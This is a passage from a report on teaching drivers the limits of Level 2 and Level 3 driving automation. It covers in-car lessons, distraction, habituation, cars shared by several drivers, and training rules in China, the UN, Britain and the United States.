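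All the drivers found a three-page flip-book on the passenger seat. Thirty could also watch a video, which played only while the car was in park. The other 31 could listen to six spoken messages of 15 to 60 seconds each, with pictures on a tablet beside the car's own screen. At six points along the route, a voice suggested to these drivers that this might be a good time to learn about the system. They could tap a large button to hear a message, tap another to decline, or ignore the offer. The video lasted about three minutes, as did the six messages together, and their content was nearly the same. Both covered what ACC and lane centering do, how to use them and where they fail.

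| | Interactive lessons | Video | Flip-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who had access to it | 31 | 30 | 61 |
| Said that they had used it | 87% | 63% | 56% |
| Said that they would use it in a rental car | 74% | 67% | 66% |

Recordings from the car confirm that drivers were interested in the interactive lessons. Of the 31 drivers, 25 (81%) played at least five of the six messages, and 23 played all of them. Only 11% of people in Mason's survey clicked on a link to a five-minute guide. Drivers seem much more willing to learn about a system when they are in the car and about to use it.

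It is less clear whether the lessons have to come during the drive. More drivers used the interactive lessons than used the video (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.04), but the car offered the lessons aloud and the video only with a message on the screen. The spoken offer may explain the difference, as Greatbatch and colleagues acknowledge. Many drivers who skipped the video read the flip-book instead. Some form of training was used by 94% of the drivers offered interactive lessons and 83% of those offered the video, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

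The study also provides little evidence about repetition. Sixteen of the 31 drivers played all six messages in a row at the first opportunity, so they heard in three minutes what was meant to be spread over two hours. Some drivers did replay messages, most often the first, which introduced the system, and the last, which covered how bad weather affects the sensors.

The researchers also did not test what anyone had learned. Drivers given the interactive lessons had the Level 2 system on for 74% of the outward trip, compared with 55% for those given the video (*p* = 0.04), but this does not show that they used it more safely. The gap on the return trip was smaller and not significant.

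The conditions favored a good response because the participants had volunteered for a study, were driving an unfamiliar car, and had just heard from a researcher that training was available. An owner who has already commuted in her car 200 times may be less receptive to a reminder about motorcycles.

### Distraction

A lesson during the drive takes some attention away from the road, which is a particular problem at Level 2. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers a mile during the longest of the Virginia Tech messages. To limit the risk, the researchers chose straight stretches with no merging traffic, scheduled the drives to avoid bad weather and roadworks as far as possible, and mounted the tablet high enough that drivers did not have to look down.

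In the video collected by Greatbatch and colleagues, about 46% of the coders' entries in both groups recorded no secondary activity while the Level 2 system was on, so the lessons did not obviously make drivers busier over the whole trip. But the researchers have not yet analyzed where drivers looked while a message was playing, which would be a much better test of whether the messages distract them. They list that question as unanswered.

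Driving can also distract people from the messages. Drivers appeared attentive throughout 40 of the 54 listening episodes, some of which contained several messages, and inattentive throughout 13. A driver who ignores a message because a truck is pulling out is right to do so, but she doesn't learn what the message was meant to teach.

Teaching only while the car is parked removes the risk, but some drivers may skip the lessons, as 11 of the 30 drivers did with the video. Another option is to give short spoken lessons during the drive, when the car detects a suitable moment. Greatbatch and colleagues suggest that it could do this using its location, speed, cameras and radar, along with traffic data. They expect a market-ready version to pose many challenges, because their own lessons relied on a route they had checked in advance. Matsuo's spoken reasons already come only after the driver has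 dealt with the takeover. Lessons during the drive are less of a problem at Level 3.

### Habituation and annoyance

People tend to react less to a warning the more often they get it. Fukuzawa, Watanuki and Kaede (2025), in *Investigating the Influence of Takeover Request Warning Methods on Driver Tension*, looked for this effect in a Level 3 simulator. Twelve men in their early twenties drove in slow traffic and received eight takeover requests, each after two to five minutes of automated driving. Each request combined a sound, a message and colored lights. The men rated the warnings during the drive, and a sensor on the foot measured skin conductance, a physical sign of arousal.

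| Warnings | Requests at which drivers felt significantly less tense than at the first |
|---|---|
| Always weak | Third and all later ones |
| Mixture of weak and strong signals, varied between requests | Fifth, seventh and eighth |
| Weak, but stronger at the third and sixth requests | Fifth, seventh and eighth |

Varying the warnings seems to have delayed the effect by a couple of requests. Fukuzawa and colleagues also suggest that a stronger warning can temporarily restore tension. The evidence for this is weak, because tension at the sixth request held up equally well with the mixed warnings.

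Even with less tension, the men took over successfully every time, and their skin conductance did not change significantly. Perhaps they had learned that they could cope. The experiment lasted only one session, so it cannot show what happens over months.

Habituation is probably a bigger problem for lessons than for takeover requests, because nothing happens to a driver who ignores a lesson. The obvious remedy is to give fewer lessons. If a car covers ten rare limits and gives a lesson on each three times a year, someone who makes ten drives a week will get 30 lessons a year, or about one every 17 drives. If the car lists all ten limits at every start, she will get 5,200 warnings a year and will soon stop reading them. A quiz can reduce the number further by dropping a limit once she has answered correctly several times.

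Even a rare message can annoy someone who is late for work. Five of the 31 drivers on Interstate 81 played no messages at all, although they had plenty of time. Owners in the focus groups wanted training they could take at their own pace. Participants in the Wisconsin workshop asked whether drivers should have to opt in or opt out.

Making lessons optional would respect that wish, but it would let a confident owner who knows little skip the lesson she needs. She couldn't skip a compulsory lesson, though she may tap through it without reading. A reasonable compromise would be a short compulsory quiz, followed by a lesson only on the questions the driver gets wrong. A well-informed driver would lose a few seconds, and anyone who refused the quiz could still drive the car without the automation.

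Rewards might also help. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, workshop participants discussed unlocking new features as drivers complete parts of the training, and offering insurance benefits to drivers who become certified on their own cars. Locking a feature until drivers have learned about it is much like making the lesson compulsory, but they may resent it less.

### Several drivers, one car

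A car that bases reminders on its own count of drives may remind the wrong person, because more than one person may drive it. Greatbatch and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tefft and colleagues in which someone other than the registered owner was driving roughly two in five of the vehicles involved in fatal crashes. That figure covers all vehicles, not only those with automation, but it suggests that a scheme aimed at owners could miss many drivers.

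Suppose a couple share a car that gives whoever is driving three reminders about motorcycles a year. If one partner does a fifth of the driving, the chance that he hears none of the three is 0.8³, or about 51%. A quiz has a similar weakness, because one partner can pass it and unlock the system for both.

The solution is to keep a separate record for each driver. The car could recognize people by their phone, seat profile or a camera, and give anyone it does not recognize a short introduction. This requires collecting more personal data, which some drivers will dislike. Asking "Have you used this system before?" is cheaper and more private, but drivers may answer dishonestly or not know what the system is.

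Renters need a first lesson more than they need repeated ones, because someone who has a car for a weekend will never see a reminder due after three weeks. Most of the Virginia Tech drivers said they would use training in a rental car, although such answers are a weak guide to what people do when they pick up a car after a long flight.

### Could lessons shift the blame?

A carmaker that teaches drivers about a limit also creates a record that it did so. If ACC fails to detect a motorcycle and someone dies, the company can point out that the driver passed a quiz on that limit. It may then feel less pressure to build a system that detects motorcycles, since a lesson costs far less than a better sensor. This argument rests on incentives, not on data about what carmakers do.

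Lesson records can also count against the carmaker if they show that it never taught a dangerous limit, or that most drivers kept getting the same question wrong. A system that thousands of trained drivers misunderstand probably has a design problem. The Wisconsin workshop concluded that education and design need to work together, and it listed a smaller burden on users among drivers' needs.

Regulators can limit the temptation by setting requirements for the car as well as for training. They could also require carmakers to report quiz results, which would help identify the limits that most need an engineering solution.

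### What carmakers provide

Carmakers already publish teaching material outside the car. For example, Ford's Canadian branch put a video about ACC and lane centering on YouTube in 2022, and Greatbatch and colleagues adapted it for their study. Drivers have to know that such a video exists and choose to watch it, and surveys on manuals and online guides suggest that many will not.

When drivers watch a video at home, the car also has no record of who has seen it. To deliver lessons on the road, the Virginia Tech researchers had to add a tablet, recording equipment and software. Modern cars have screens, speakers and a connection for updates, so the hardware is not a serious obstacle. It is harder to choose safe moments, keep the content up to date and recognize the driver.

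### China's guidance and its binding standard

In 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued guidance on approving, recalling and updating connected cars, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*. Under the guidance, makers of Level 2 cars should explain the driver's responsibility, the system's capabilities and limits, and how to use it correctly. Manuals and training materials should be concise, illustrated and easy for ordinary users to follow. Carmakers should provide the information through the printed manual, the car's screen, their website and other effective channels. They should also avoid names and advertising that suggest the car can drive itself.

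Under a separate provision of the guidance, the carmaker should tell the user before each software update what the update is for, what will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile, and the user has to agree. Afterwards, the carmaker should report the result. This is a form of repeated education, but one person can agree on behalf of everyone who drives the car, and a driver can agree without reading the list of changes.

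A second set of guidelines appeared in the same year. Wang and colleagues say the Ministry of Public Security issued them after several fatal crashes, and that they required carmakers to run robust training programs for users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. It is uncertain how far the guidelines bound carmakers, because Wang and colleagues cite a road safety association and a legal duty would not usually be called "guidelines".

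China's position became firmer in September 2025, when the industry ministry published a draft mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems. According to Yicai's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, the draft required the car to confirm after each start that the driver had completed training. The system could not activate until the car had done this and had also confirmed that the driver had read and understood the instructions.

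A car could satisfy that requirement by looking up a record of one lesson taken years earlier. The draft would also have required the car to display a message, no later than the first activation after each start, reminding the driver to keep doing her part of the driving. Drivers would therefore have been reminded repeatedly of their responsibility, but not necessarily of the system's limits. DeGuzman's results give some support for that focus on responsibility, although people soon stop noticing a message that appears at every start.

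全国汽车标准化技术委员会's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), the explanatory notes from China's automotive standards committee, attributes a series of crashes both to inadequate systems and to drivers who misused them. Training, instructions, driver monitoring and lockouts are meant to reduce misuse. A lockout would temporarily disable the system for a driver who took her hands off the wheel or her eyes off the road too many times. To address inadequate systems, the draft included road trials and track tests, such as one with an overturned car blocking the lane. Requiring both kinds of measures partly answers the worry about blame, because carmakers could not use driver education as a substitute for making the system safer.

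The authorities approved the final standard, GB 47955-2026, in the summer of 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* and Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) both report that the standard includes requirements for user instructions and training. Neither mentions the check after each start, so it is unclear whether the final standard still includes it. *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* (Li, 2026) describes the standard as stricter than international regulations.

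The standard will affect a large market, because Gasgoo reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have Level 2 functions. But it will take time to reach drivers. According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, the draft proposed that newly approved models comply from January 2027 and already approved models from January 2028. Someone who buys a used 2025 car may not encounter the new training for many years, if ever.

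A separate mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems from July 1, 2027 (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026).

### The UN regulations, Britain and the United States

Two United Nations regulations bind carmakers in the countries that apply them. No. 171 covers Level 2 systems and served as a model for the Chinese draft. It requires carmakers to give drivers clear information about the system free of charge, in addition to the manual. It has no training check, and Yicai presents the one in the Chinese draft as one of China's adjustments to the UN rule. No. 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping on highways and relies mainly on the car, which has to check that the driver is available, request a takeover in good time, and stop if she does not respond. Neither regulation requires drivers to pass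 a test or repeat a lesson.

Wang and colleagues summarize advice from Britain and the United States on educating drivers. In 2021, Britain's Department for Transport discussed ways to teach people to use automated lane keeping safely, including training modules in the car, demonstrations at the point of sale, quick guides, online courses and simulators. In-car modules would suit repeated education, but the department's discussion of them does not require anyone to build them.

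In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) treats consumer education and training as a core safety consideration in its voluntary guidance on automated driving systems, a term that does not include Level 2. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials who license drivers, recommends that driver education cover what automation can and cannot do, how to switch it on and off, and the risks of relying on it too much. This would mostly reach learners, because experienced drivers rarely have to take another course. They may buy their first car with Level 2 automation decades after their driving test.

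| Rule or advice | Level | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2025 guidance on approval, recalls and updates | 2 | Information on limits, plus a notice before and after every software update | Official guidance |
| China's GB 47955-2026 | 2 | Instructions and user training; the draft added a check after each start | Yes, from January 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | 2 | Information, with no test or repeated lesson | Yes, where countries apply it |
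| UN Regulation No. 157 | 3 | Mainly safeguards in the car, with no test or repeated lesson | Yes, where countries apply it |
| Britain's Department for Transport, 2021 | 3 | Suggests lessons in the car, demonstrations and guides | No |
| NHTSA guidance | 3 and above | Consumer education and training | No |
| AAMVA recommendations | Not limited to one level | Automation as a subject in driver education | No |

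Safety ratings could encourage repeated education without a new law. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, already has a section on consumer information in its protocol for grading assisted driving. If it gave extra points to cars that check what their drivers know and teach them again when necessary, carmakers would have a commercial reason to offer this and could still choose how to do it.
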